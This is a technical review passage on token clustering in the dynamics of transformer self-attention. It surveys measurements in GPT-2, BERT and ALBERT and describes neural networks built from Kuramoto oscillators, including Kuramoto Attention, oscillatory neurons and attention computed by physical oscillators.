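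Feed-forward networks with new random weights in each layer can have the opposite effect. As the section on noise explained, they push all the tokens together and can merge them. A force that stays the same from layer to layer can hold tokens apart at fixed positions, but no such positions exist when the force is random.

Rodríguez Abella and colleagues describe tests of the combined effect in two trained language models with causal masks, GPT-2 XL and GPT-Neo 2.7B. To make the networks deeper, the experimenters fed the tokens from the last layer back into the first, again and again. They used 100 prompts of 200 random tokens each, and measured

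$$1 - \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{x_1\cdot x_i}{\|x_1\|\,\|x_i\|},$$

which is zero only if every token points in the same direction as the first. The measure fell to zero with the feed-forward layers and without them, for trained weights and for random ones. So neither the outside force nor the learned value matrices produced a lasting split in these runs. The feed-forward layers did change the speed: they made GPT-2 XL converge faster and GPT-Neo more slowly.

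The collapse needs more depth than the models normally have. After one pass through GPT-2 XL, the tokens of an ordinary English sentence decoded to garbled text that still contained many different words. After two passes most of the words were repetitions, and after four nearly every token decoded to "The". The model normally uses one pass, and its layers were not trained to process their own output.

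## What trained transformers show

The theorems so far describe simplified networks, so we need measurements to find out whether tokens in trained transformers behave the same way. For large β, the SA dynamics predict that clusters form early and last for many layers, and that the interaction energy never falls. Trained models do form clusters, but the evidence that these clusters last is weaker, and the interaction energy does fall.

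### A model that repeats one layer

Many of the theorems assume the same matrices at every depth. ALBERT meets this assumption because it repeats a single layer. Its layer number counts repetitions of one fixed rule, as time does in the theory, and experimenters can run the model beyond its normal depth without new weights.

Geshkovski and colleagues ran ALBERT XLarge on one paragraph from a random Wikipedia article and plotted histograms of the cosines between all pairs of tokens at successive layers. The share of pairs with a cosine close to 1 had grown by the 24th and last layer, and it grew further when they applied the model's shared layer 48 times, twice the normal depth.

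Tokens in this model have 2,048 entries, so the cosine of two random tokens is usually within a few hundredths of zero, and a peak near 1 cannot be chance. The histogram's shape also helps distinguish clusters, which produce a separate group of pairs near 1, from the equal-angle model, in which the whole histogram would move to the right as one narrow peak. However, the test used only one paragraph and did not include an untrained network for comparison.

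Geshkovski and colleagues also checked whether a trained model, ALBERT XLarge, meets the conditions of their hyperplane theorem for tokens that can change length. They found that two of its 16 heads, numbers 5 and 14, satisfy all of them. The check covers only part of what each head does, because the matrices they examined are 128 by 128, while a head in this model maps tokens with 2,048 entries to 128 numbers.

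High cosines can also arise without clusters. *Mechanisms of Non-Monotonic Scaling in Vision Transformers* (2025), a study of image models, reports that the average cosine between tokens is high in most layers, largely because all tokens of an image share a common direction. Suppose each token is the sum of a shared vector and an individual part, and the individual parts have equal length and are at right angles to each other and to the shared vector. If the shared vector is more than three times as long as the individual parts, every pair of tokens has a cosine above 0.9, although each token is equally far from all the others. Subtracting the average token before computing the cosines removes this effect.

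### Seven models compared

The most detailed test of the predictions is *Part 1*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong that opens a planned series of about ten. It covers seven trained models: four sizes of GPT-2 with 12 to 48 layers, BERT-base, and the base and XLarge versions of ALBERT, which the author ran for a maximum of 48 to 60 repetitions. The main prompts were four English texts of 23 to 489 tokens. The author later added a non-English text, source code and mathematical notation, but lists the results for the full set of prompts as unfinished.

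At every layer, the author scaled each token to length 1 and computed all pairwise cosines. One measure is the share of pairs with a cosine above 0.9. If the tokens formed $k$ equal, tight and well-separated clusters, this share would be about $1/k$. Another measure, the effective rank, estimates how many independent directions the tokens occupy. It comes from the singular values $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$ of the matrix whose rows are the tokens:

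$$\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k\log p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j\sigma_j}.$$

It equals 1 if all tokens point in the same direction, and $k$ if they are spread equally over $k$ perpendicular directions.

All seven models developed a peak of cosines near 1, but they differed in how far the merging went:

| Model | Normal depth | Highest share of pairs above 0.9 | Lowest effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
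| ALBERT-base | 12 | about 1.0 | about 1.4 |
| ALBERT XLarge | 24 | below 0.30 | above 55 |
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 0.87 to 0.97 | about 1.6 |
| GPT-2 large | 36 | not reported | about 5.5 |

The figures for ALBERT XLarge come from runs of 48 repetitions, and its effective rank refers to long prompts. In these runs, the tokens were far from consensus and did not sit in a handful of tight clusters. Tokens at $k$ points have an effective rank of at most $k$, so a rank above 55 means that many tokens were still spread out. The histogram of Geshkovski and colleagues is compatible with this, since it shows only that the number of close pairs grows.

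These shares use cosines without subtracting the average token, so a direction common to the tokens may account for part of them. A density-based clustering algorithm did find clusters. Linking each token to its nearest neighbour also produced closed groups, which at the stable layers mostly joined different words instead of copies of the same word.

### Do the clusters last?

The author defined a plateau as at least three consecutive layers in which the share of close pairs varies by less than 10% of its average. This test is lenient because it counts stretches in which no pair has a cosine above 0.9, as well as stretches after all the tokens have merged.

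Two further measures give better support. One compares the pattern of token similarities in neighbouring layers after subtracting the average token, and the other counts the tokens that keep the same nearest neighbour. With layers excluded where the tokens had nearly merged, both measures showed plateaus at the same depths. In the larger GPT-2 models, the first plateau began at about the same layer for every prompt, while in BERT the starting layer depended on the text.

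The author also tracked individual clusters from layer to layer. On a Wikipedia paragraph of about 450 tokens, ALBERT-base formed about 287 clusters over 48 repetitions of its shared layer. The clusters lasted about five layers on average and 27 at most, and there were about 57 mergers. A few long-lived clusters fit the theory, but the typical cluster was short-lived. The author plans to recompute these counts after correcting the code.

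Metastability also requires the clusters to last much longer than they take to form. The author first divided the length of the plateaus by the number of layers the model needed to merge a text of one repeated word. The ratio was 8.0 for BERT, 0.45 for GPT-2 medium and 8.2 for GPT-2 large. But the two lengths came from different inputs, and BERT's ratio was high mainly because BERT merged the repeated word after a single layer. The author withdrew these ratios and defined a new one that takes both lengths from the same text, but has not yet reported any values. There are therefore no valid numbers yet to support the post's claim that the two time scales are separate in sufficiently deep models.

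It is also unclear whether training causes the clusters. According to the post's summary, an untrained ALBERT-base does not form them, but the conclusion lists the results for this control as still to come. In the earlier tests on GPT-2 XL and GPT-Neo, which passed the tokens through the whole network repeatedly, tokens merged with random weights too. Both findings could be true, since an untrained network might need more depth to form clusters.

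### The energy falls in every model

The author computed the interaction energy at every layer for β = 0.1, 1, 2 and 5, and counted a fall only if it exceeded 0.1% of the energy's value. The energy rose overall from the first layer to the last, but it fell at least once in every model for every prompt and every β.

A fall means that some tokens moved apart, which cannot happen on average under the SA dynamics. Even a small fall can cross the threshold, such as a drop of 0.01 in the average cosine at β = 0.1. The author has not yet published the sizes of the falls and regards the result as most reliable at moderate β.

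The result rules out the SA dynamics as a literal description of these networks, but it contradicts no theorem, because the proof that the energy rises requires compatible matrices and no feed-forward layers. The author suspects the value matrix, since negative eigenvalues can make attention push tokens apart. That is plausible, but the measurement compares tokens after complete layers, so the feed-forward network could be responsible instead. The query and key matrices may also contribute, because attention can draw together tokens that match according to $Q$ and $K$ while the plain cosines, which determine the energy, go down. Measuring the energy just before and after each attention step would distinguish the value-matrix explanation from the feed-forward one.

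The author also looked for clusters in the attention weights. The weights became more concentrated with depth, which corresponds to a larger effective β, but this result is provisional. In a second test, the author rescaled each attention matrix until all its rows and columns summed to 1, then measured how close the tokens came to splitting into groups that don't attend to each other.

The author withheld the GPT-2 results of this test because the model's causal mask could produce such groups by itself. In fact, the mask fully determines the result. The first token attends only to itself, so the first row has a single 1, in the first column. That column must also sum to 1, so its other entries are zero. Repeating the argument row by row gives the identity matrix, in which every token is its own group, whatever the text. The author planned to correct for the mask by subtracting the value for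 evenly spread masked attention, but this would not help, because that matrix also becomes the identity.

### What sets the speed of collapse

ALBERT-base collapsed within about 24 repetitions, while ALBERT XLarge, whose token vectors have almost three times as many entries, had not collapsed after 48. This comparison does not test the consensus theorem of Geshkovski and colleagues for $d \ge 3$, because the theorem does not give a speed of collapse. The author treats the result as a refutation, on the mistaken reading that the theorem predicts faster collapse in higher dimensions.

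In place of dimension, the author proposes the spectral radius of the value matrix, the size of its largest eigenvalue, and argues that a smaller radius means slower collapse. The numbers in the post do not support this well:

- The post gives no radius for ALBERT-base, so the comparison with ALBERT XLarge, whose radius is 1.28, is incomplete.
- BERT has the smallest radius, 0.94, but merged the repeated word after one layer. GPT-2 medium has a radius of 3.21 and needed ten.
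- The author estimates that ALBERT XLarge would need about 75 repetitions to collapse, from the formula $\log(0.9)/\log(1.278)$. This actually equals −0.43.

The value matrix could still affect the speed, but instead of its own eigenvalues, the relevant ones are those of the combined matrix $F$ from the previous section, which includes the heads' output matrix. Near consensus, each layer shrinks the differences between tokens to about $1/|1+\lambda_1|$ of their previous size, where $\lambda_1$ is the principal eigenvalue of $F$.

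*Analogies between Transformer Layers and Power Method* (Li and Altafini, 2026) computes these eigenvalues for four sizes of ALBERT. For the base model, $\lambda_1 = 3.86$, so each layer shrinks the differences between tokens to about 21% of their previous size. For XLarge, $\lambda_1$ is about 1.55, and each layer shrinks them to about 39%. The base model should therefore merge its tokens faster, as the forum author observed. But even the slower rate would reduce differences a thousandfold in eight layers, so it cannot explain why ALBERT XLarge had not collapsed after 48. Its tokens may never have come close enough together for this rate to apply.

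### Attention without feed-forward layers

Li and Altafini also tested whether trained attention brings tokens to the predicted consensus. They left out the feed-forward networks, started from random tokens and rescaled each token to length 1 after every layer. All four ALBERT models quickly reached consensus, as one of them had in Altafini's earlier test. The tokens never split into two opposite groups, although such a split is a possible resting state for a single head.

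The point where the tokens meet depends on the eigenvalues of $F$. In the base model, the two largest eigenvalues are 3.86 and 3.77, and their eigenvectors are almost parallel. Twelve layers are too few for the principal eigenvector to dominate, so the tokens often end up somewhere in the plane of the two eigenvectors. When Li and Altafini extended the model to 60 layers, the tokens typically aligned with the principal eigenvector.

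In ALBERT XLarge, the principal eigenvalues are a complex pair, $1.549 \pm 0.060i$, so the tokens gather but their common position keeps circling in a plane. These values imply that a full turn takes about 270 layers, so the tokens complete less than a tenth of a turn in the model's 24 layers. This is a trained example of the moving clusters that rotating value matrices produce in linear attention.

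In BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, the matrix $F$ differs from layer to layer. Li and Altafini sent 10,000 tokens through each layer of nine models from these families and measured how closely the tokens aligned with that layer's principal eigenvector. In nearly all layers, more than half of the tokens became better aligned. The alignment remained weak and did not build up with depth, because the next layer pulls tokens in a different direction and the largest eigenvalue is usually only slightly larger than the second.

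To check that this gap matters, they changed only the last layer, adding a matrix with one very large eigenvalue, whose eigenvector they chose. Almost all tokens then aligned with that eigenvector.

Restoring the feed-forward networks, the input embeddings and the original normalisation weakened the alignment with the principal eigenvector in every family. The tokens reportedly still reach consensus, but in a different direction. This conflicts with the forum result for ALBERT XLarge. The feed-forward network may explain the difference, since ALBERT applies the same one in every layer, and even a weak constant force can keep clusters apart for ever. Running both measurements on the same prompts, with and without that network, would show whether it does.

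All of these measurements concern BERT, ALBERT, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, which date from 2018 to 2021. We know of no comparable test on a language model released in 2025 or 2026.

### Is clustering useful?

Merged tokens cannot carry different information, so we might expect training to avoid consensus. Pham, Nguyen The and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamical Properties of Tokens in Self-Attention and Effects of Positional Encoding*, tested a related idea on tokens that can change length. Their theory concerns the matrix $A = SV^{-1}$, where $S = Q^\top K$ is the score matrix. Let $f(u) = \log\sum_j e^{u\cdot Sx_j}$. Attention without normalisation then satisfies

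$$A\,\frac{dx_i}{dt} = \nabla f(x_i).$$

Because $f$ is convex, the difference between the gradients at two tokens points, roughly speaking, from one token to the other. So if $A$ is symmetric and positive definite, distances between tokens measured with $A$ never shrink. If $A$ is instead negative definite, they never grow, and if $S$ is also positive definite, all tokens converge to the origin.

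Pham and colleagues trained models whose attention matrices had to satisfy one of these conditions, and averaged the results over five runs. For the two text datasets, lower numbers are better:

| Constraint | EnWik8 (bits per character) | WikiText-103 (test perplexity) | ImageNet (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.331 | 32.37 | 71.80% |
| Tokens shrink to the origin | 1.350 | 33.05 | 71.34% |
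| Mixed | 1.345 | 32.78 | 71.60% |
| Tokens move apart | 1.324 | 32.07 | 71.96% |

The opposite constraint also limits what a model can learn, but it slightly improved the results, so the harm probably doesn't come from the limit alone. The differences are consistent but small, about 2% in perplexity at most.

The table does not show that clustering is harmful. Shrinking to the origin differs from consensus on the sphere, and under the best-performing constraint, the tokens formed a few groups, with those in each group moving off in similar directions. After rescaling to length 1, each group would be a cluster. Pham and colleagues also found such groups in GPT-2 without any constraint.

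In *Clustering in pure-attention hardmax transformers and its role in sentiment analysis* (2024), Alcalde, Fantuzzi and Zuazua replaced softmax with hardmax, the limit of very large β, in which a token attends only to its best match. They proved that the tokens then settle into clusters determined by a few tokens, called leaders. They also trained a small model of this type to decide whether a text expresses a positive or negative opinion. The leaders were the words that carried the most meaning, and the less informative words gathered around them. The experiment shows that clustering can summarise a text for a simple task, but because the researchers built the model around the theorem, it does not show whether ordinary transformers learn to do the same.

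Training might also make tokens cluster and then separate again. Isobe, Inoue and Imaizumi (2026), in *Training-Induced Escape from Token Clustering in a Mean-Field Formulation of Transformers*, studied noisy attention in which training adjusts only the feed-forward networks and penalises large weights. They proved that in a sufficiently deep network with the best possible weights, the tokens stay close to one clustered state in all but the first and last layers, if they start with some bias towards it. Attention forms the cluster without adding to the weight penalty, so the network uses its feed-forward weights mainly at the end, where they can move the tokens to wherever the task requires.

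Their simulations with 64 tokens on a circle showed this pattern, but they did not test pretrained transformers. They mention two similar findings in real models: researchers can remove large blocks of middle layers with little damage, and some multilingual models change their tokens sharply in the final layers. In this model the energy can fall near the end, which suggests checking whether the measured falls in energy occurred in late layers, but the forum author does not list the layers.

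### An order parameter over text positions

*Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models* (Ugail and Howard, 2026) applies Kuramoto's order parameter directly to a language model, but it does not measure whether tokens merge. Its method comes from brain research, where scientists compare the rhythms of signals recorded at different places.

In one experiment, GPT-2 medium generated 256 tokens, and 32 randomly chosen entries of the newest token's vector were recorded in each of four layers. This gave 128 signals, each with one value per generated token. Each signal was filtered to keep only fluctuations with a period of about 7 to 20 tokens, and its phase was computed. The order parameter $R$ of the 128 phases is 1 if all the signals rise and fall together.

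The "oscillators" here are entries of the vectors, and time runs along the text instead of through the layers. If the tokens in a layer had reached consensus, meaning they had all merged, each of the layer's signals would be constant and would have no phase.

Ugail and Howard also use the word metastability in another sense, for the standard deviation of $R$ over time. They compared ordinary generation on reasoning prompts with prompts that ask for repetition, very random sampling, and two kinds of damage to the network, with 15 runs each. The standard deviation was between 0.039 and 0.041 in all five conditions. For comparison, 128 completely independent random phases would give

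$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\pi/4}{128}} \approx 0.041,$$

so these values provide no evidence that the signals synchronise.

The study's main result concerns an index that combines this quantity with a measure of how long fluctuations persist along the text. The index was highest for the reasoning prompts, but after correction for multiple comparisons, it differed significantly only from the index for very random sampling. Ugail and Howard note that their conditions also differ in how varied and repetitive the generated text is, which alone could affect the index.

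## Networks built from oscillators

Several researchers have built the Kuramoto model into neural networks instead of using it to analyse them. Their results can show whether synchronisation is useful as a step in a computation, but not whether ordinary transformers synchronise their tokens, because the designers wrote the coupling into the architecture. Each of these networks also contains something that prevents full consensus, such as a coupling that can change sign, an offset, or a separate push for each unit.

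### Kuramoto Attention

Nunley (2026), in *Kuramoto Attention*, built a language model in which each token consists of $k$ phases. Let $\theta_{i,c}$ be phase $c$ of token $i$. The score of token $j$ for token $i$ measures how well their phases agree:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{\tau}{\sqrt k}\sum_{c=1}^k g_{i,c}\,h_{j,c}\,\cos\big(\theta_{i,c}-\theta_{j,c}+\omega_c(i-j)\big).$$

The network computes the positive numbers $g_{i,c}$ and $h_{j,c}$ from the two tokens, and they determine how much each phase counts. The learned scale $\tau$ acts like an inverse temperature. Softmax with a causal mask turns the scores into attention weights, and each phase then moves in the direction

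$$a_{i,c} = \sum_{j\le i} A_{ij}\,\sin(\theta_{j,c}-\theta_{i,c}).$$

For fixed attention weights, this is exactly the Kuramoto coupling, with $A_{ij}$ as the coupling strengths. The layer is also close to the SA dynamics. If each token has a single phase, all $g$ and $h$ equal 1, and $\omega_c = 0$, then the update direction is the SA velocity on a circle with $\beta = \tau$ and a causal mask. With more phases, each phase stays on its own circle, whereas SA fixes only the length of the whole token.

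The term $\omega_c(i-j)$ is a rotary position embedding, here a phase drift that grows with the distance between two tokens in the text. Nunley calls the rates $\omega_c$ the layer's natural frequencies. The comparison is loose, because a natural frequency turns an oscillator's phase, while this drift enters only the score and so affects which tokens couple without turning any phase.

The layer then multiplies $a_{i,c}$ by a learned gate and limits the size of the step. When the gate is negative, the token moves away from the tokens it attends to. An ordinary feed-forward network completes the layer.

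Nunley compared this model with a transformer of the same size on 100 million characters of Wikipedia (enwiki8) and on Python code (CodeParrot). Both models had four layers and one head. The table gives the validation loss in bits per character, or per byte for code, so lower is better:

| Data and model size | Measure | Kuramoto Attention | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, 1 million parameters | mean | 1.637 | 1.616 |
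| Wikipedia, 5 million | median | 1.449 | 1.452 |
| Wikipedia, 5 million | mean | 1.465 | 1.456 |
| Code, 1 million | mean | 1.246 | 1.231 |
| Code, 5 million | mean | 1.130 | 1.142 |

The median and the mean differ for the larger Wikipedia models because one of the six Kuramoto runs went wrong in the first epoch and finished at 1.546, while the other five averaged 1.449. Without that run, the two models are about equal on Wikipedia at five million parameters. Kuramoto Attention is about 1% better on code, but it processes only half as many tokens per second during training and needs more than twice the memory.

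Nunley then removed or replaced parts of the one-million-parameter model, adjusting its width each time to keep the number of parameters the same. Removing the feed-forward network raised the loss by 0.27. Replacing the phase average with a learned value projection, as in a standard transformer, raised it by 0.25, so the Kuramoto step helps in this design. Removing the gate that can reverse the pull raised the loss by 0.11, so the network does better when it can also push tokens apart.

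The trained phases spread out with depth, so they do not move towards consensus either. The order parameter over all tokens falls from layer to layer, while a local version, which weights each token by its attention weight, stays near 1 in every layer. Nunley concludes that tokens synchronise with the tokens they attend to while the whole population stays diverse. But the local measure is also near 1 whenever a token gives almost all its attention to one token, which may be itself, so a value near 1 is not enough to show that groups of tokens have synchronised.

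### Copying needs the next token

Nunley's second paper, *Attention as Frustrated Synchronization* (2026), examines where Kuramoto Attention performs worse than the transformer. It sorts the characters of the validation text by copy depth, the length of the longest string that ends at that character and also appears earlier in the context. Kuramoto Attention did worse at every depth. The gap was by far the largest at depths of 16 to 23, where it averaged 0.42 bits per character over three runs. It ranged from 0.19 to 0.65 across the runs, and much of it came from a few depths.

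These are the places where the text repeats itself and the model only has to continue the copy. Nunley argues that a pull towards agreement is the wrong operation for this. Attention finds the earlier occurrence, but the update moves the token towards that occurrence, even though the prediction depends on what came after it.

The remedy is to couple token $i$ to the successor of each token it attends to. If $\delta_j = \theta_{j+1}-\theta_j$ is the change in phase from token $j$ to the next one, then

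$$\sin(\theta_{j+1}-\theta_i) = \sin(\theta_j-\theta_i+\delta_j).$$

The Kuramoto–Sakaguchi model, a standard variant of the Kuramoto model, has the same form but with a constant angle in place of $\delta_j$. Physicists call this angle a frustration because it makes oscillators settle at an offset from one another instead of in agreement. In Nunley's layer, the angle comes from the text.

Suppose a token has phase 10° and attends to an earlier token that also has phase 10°, whose successor has phase 70°. The Kuramoto pull is $\sin 0° = 0$, so the token's phase doesn't change. The new pull uses the successor's phase, so it is $\sin 60° = 0.87$ and moves the token towards 70°.

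The new network also adds $\sin 2x$ and $\sin 3x$ terms to the coupling. With one million parameters and 30 epochs of training on Wikipedia, it reached a loss of 1.605, compared with 1.626 for the transformer. It beat the transformer by 0.07 to 0.14 bits per character at copy depths of four and above, and was about equal at smaller depths. The advantage held in single runs with up to eight million parameters. Each training step takes three to four times as long as the transformer's, but the network needs fewer steps. At four and eight million parameters, it reached the transformer's average final loss in 70% of the time the transformer took.

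The successor term seems to matter most. In a short test with one run, removing it raised the loss by 0.076, the largest effect that Nunley measured. Removing the constant frustration angles, which the layer also learns, made no difference by the end of training. The oscillators may not be responsible for the gain at all, because the transformer in the comparison had no direct access to successors. A transformer whose attention also averages the successors might improve just as much, but Nunley did not test this.

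### Unequal frequencies keep nodes apart

In graph neural networks, the counterpart of consensus is the oversmoothing mentioned with the opinion models. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *From Coupled Oscillators to Graph Neural Networks*, treated it as synchronisation. They started from an existing network, GRAND, whose simplest version follows

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = \sum_j a_{ij}\,(x_j-x_i).$$

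The weights $a_{ij}$ come from softmax attention between the nodes' starting features and then stay fixed, so this is the French–DeGroot opinion model in continuous time. It is also what remains of the Kuramoto model with identical oscillators when the differences are small enough to replace $\sin x$ with $x$. Nguyen and colleagues restored the sine and added a natural frequency for each node:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = \omega_i + K\sum_j a_{ij}\,\sin(x_j-x_i).$$

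The sine acts on each entry of the feature vector separately. The frequency $\omega_i$ is a learned linear function of the node's input features, so different nodes usually have different frequencies.

They proved that the nodes cannot all converge to the same value if any two frequencies $\omega_i$ and $\omega_j$ differ. If the nodes did converge, every sine would tend to zero, and the difference between nodes $i$ and $j$ would change at a rate approaching $\omega_i-\omega_j$. That rate is not zero, so the two nodes would move apart again.

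Take two nodes with one feature each, which give half their weight to themselves and half to each other. If their frequencies differ by 0.5 and $K = 1$, the difference $D$ between them follows

$$\frac{dD}{dt} = 0.5 - \sin D,$$

and settles at $D = 0.52$. The nodes then move at the same speed but stay apart, a state called frequency synchronisation. With $K = 2$ the gap shrinks to 0.25. The theorem guarantees only that the gap is not zero, so strong coupling can still make nodes hard to tell apart.

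On six standard datasets for classifying the nodes of a graph, the new network was the most accurate of the eight compared, beating the next best by 0.3 to 1.8 percentage points. Nguyen and colleagues also varied the depth on two of the datasets. The accuracy of plain GRAND fell sharply as depth increased, but that of the Kuramoto network did not.

A version of GRAND that adds each node's starting features at every step also kept its accuracy. This suggests that this constant push matters more than the sine, because the proof works equally well for the linear equation. An ordinary transformer has no such push, so the result suggests a way to change transformers but does not explain why trained ones keep their tokens apart.

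### Oscillators as neurons

Miyato, Löwe and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons*, replaced the basic units of a network with oscillators. Each oscillator is a unit vector with a few entries, and a token consists of many of them. One step of the update is

$$x_i \leftarrow \mathrm{Norm}\Big(x_i + \gamma\Big[\Omega_i x_i + P_{x_i}\Big(c_i + \sum_j J_{ij}x_j\Big)\Big]\Big).$$

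*Binding threshold units with artificial oscillatory neurons* (2025) identifies the underlying equation as the Lohe model. The learned matrices $J_{ij}$ can make two oscillators align or oppose each other, and $\gamma$ is a learned step size. The vector $c_i$, which comes from the input and stays constant during the updates, pulls each oscillator in its own direction. The network repeats the step many times with the same parameters before passing the result to the next layer.

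If the couplings are symmetric and some further conditions hold, every step of the continuous version lowers the energy

$$E = -\frac12\sum_{i,j} x_i\cdot J_{ij}x_j - \sum_i c_i\cdot x_i.$$

This energy has the opposite sign to the interaction energy used for SA, so a lower value means better agreement with the couplings. Miyato and colleagues do not require the couplings to be symmetric, because the networks performed better without that constraint. Their strongest versions take the couplings from ordinary softmax attention between tokens, so the energy is not guaranteed to fall, although it settled in their experiments. *Selective Synchronization Attention* (2026) proposes replacing attention itself with a formula based on synchronisation.

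Miyato and colleagues tested whether the network could find the objects in an image without labels. They trained it on unlabelled images, grouped its output features into clusters, and compared the clusters with the true objects. On CLEVRTex, a set of computer-generated scenes with textured objects, the network scored 88.5 out of 100, compared with 92.9 for the best specialised method. On real photographs, its overlap with the objects was the best of the methods compared on the Pascal VOC dataset, but not on COCO. It beat the same kind of network without the Kuramoto update on every dataset. This supports the idea that synchronisation can group features that belong to one object, which is the kind of clustering the theory predicts for attention.

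The second main test was Sudoku, with 31 to 42 given digits in the training puzzles and 17 to 34 in the harder test puzzles. The oscillator network solved 89.5% of the harder puzzles, compared with 34.4% for a network that repeats the same attention layer and 5.2% for an ordinary transformer.

Much of that lead comes from how Miyato and colleagues ran the network. For each puzzle, they started it from 4,096 random states and kept the answer with the lowest energy. Without this selection, the network's accuracy rose from 17% to 52% when it ran for more steps than in training, while the repeated attention layer's rose from 14% to 34%. The energy indicates which answers are likely to be correct, whereas majority voting over the same answers did not improve accuracy. The task also differs from reaching consensus, since the digits in a row must all be different.

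The network also resisted small image changes designed to cause errors. A version with both convolution and attention correctly classified 51.6% of CIFAR-10 images altered this way, although it had trained only on unaltered ones. A standard network, ResNet-18, got none right but was more accurate on unaltered images (94.4% against 91.2%). Miyato and colleagues expect their network to do poorly on tasks that require memory, because an oscillator always has length 1 and so cannot shrink to zero to represent a missing feature.

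### Attention computed by physical oscillators

Oscillators also exist as physical devices, and some researchers hope that such devices could compute attention with less energy than digital chips. *Computing with Coupled Oscillator Networks* (Allibhoy and Pasqualetti, 2026) lists electrical circuits, superconducting Josephson junctions, magnetic oscillators, coupled lasers and tiny mechanical resonators among the candidates. The oscillators would compute by settling into a stable state.

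Pasqualetti and Guo (2026), in *Attention by Synchronization in Coupled Oscillator Networks*, designed an attention mechanism for this purpose. Each position $j$ in the text has an anchor $u_j$, a learned unit vector that stays fixed. Each token $i$ has a free oscillator $z_i$, which the anchors pull with positive strengths $w_{ij}$ computed from the tokens:

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = P_{z_i}\,p_i, \qquad p_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,u_j.$$

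The oscillator turns until it points along $p_i$. The attention weights then follow from its cosine with each anchor:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{1+z_i\cdot u_j}{\sum_l (1+z_i\cdot u_l)}.$$

For example, if three anchors lie on a circle at 0°, 90° and 180° with strengths 2, 1 and 0.5, then $p_i = (1.5, 1)$ and the oscillator settles at 34°. Its cosines with the anchors are 0.83, 0.55 and −0.83, which give attention weights of 0.52, 0.44 and 0.05.

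Pasqualetti and Guo proved that if $p_i$ is not zero, the oscillator reaches this position from every starting point except the one exactly opposite. The proof is much simpler than those of the consensus theorems because the free oscillators do not influence each other. Each one locks on to fixed references, so the tokens synchronise with an outside signal and not with each other.

They trained the networks in software, using the formula for the final position. With oscillators on a circle, they compared the mechanism with softmax on two small classification tasks:

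- **Recognising spoken words:** the two mechanisms were equally accurate, at about 90%, when both had information about position. Without it, the oscillators seemed to win by one point, but their anchors already encode position. Shuffling the order of the sound frames cost them 17 points and left softmax unchanged.
- **Subject–verb agreement:** the networks had to choose the correct verb form in sentences such as "The keys on the table are". In a very small network, 3 of 50 oscillator runs failed to train properly, compared with 12 of 50 for softmax. The successful runs were within two points of each other, and in a larger network both mechanisms reached 98%.

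Softmax was better at language modelling, with a perplexity (lower is better) of 99.0 on the WikiText-2 dataset, compared with 110.7 for oscillators on a circle and 102.6 for oscillators with 32 entries. The gap shrinks roughly like the number of entries to the power −0.42, so halving it takes about five times as many entries. It shrinks faster on a set of simple stories.

The formula for the weights explains part of the gap. On a circle, one angle determines all of a token's attention weights, however long the text is. The weights are also spread widely, because nothing in the formula sharpens them as a large β does in softmax. Raising $1+z_i\cdot u_j$ to the fourth power before normalising improved the results, but this would require extra digital processing in hardware.

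The energy saving is still hypothetical. Pasqualetti and Guo give no energy figures and compare only the number of digital operations in the step that differs from softmax. This number would fall by a factor of about 12 if the device did the settling, the readout and the normalisation. The estimate counts one exponential as ten simple operations and assumes a simple function that needs few operations to compute the strengths $w_{ij}$. With the function that the trained models use, the factor is only 1.2, although the simpler function worked about as well in their tests. The count leaves out loading the strengths into the device and the dot products between tokens, which both mechanisms compute digitally.

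A physical device would also have to stop after a finite time. In simulations on a circle, 84% of the oscillators came close to their final position within 30 units of time, and 99% did so within 5,000. With 32 entries, 98% did so within 30 units. However, the established hardware uses oscillators with a single phase, and no device has yet been shown to run the versions that come closest to softmax on language.
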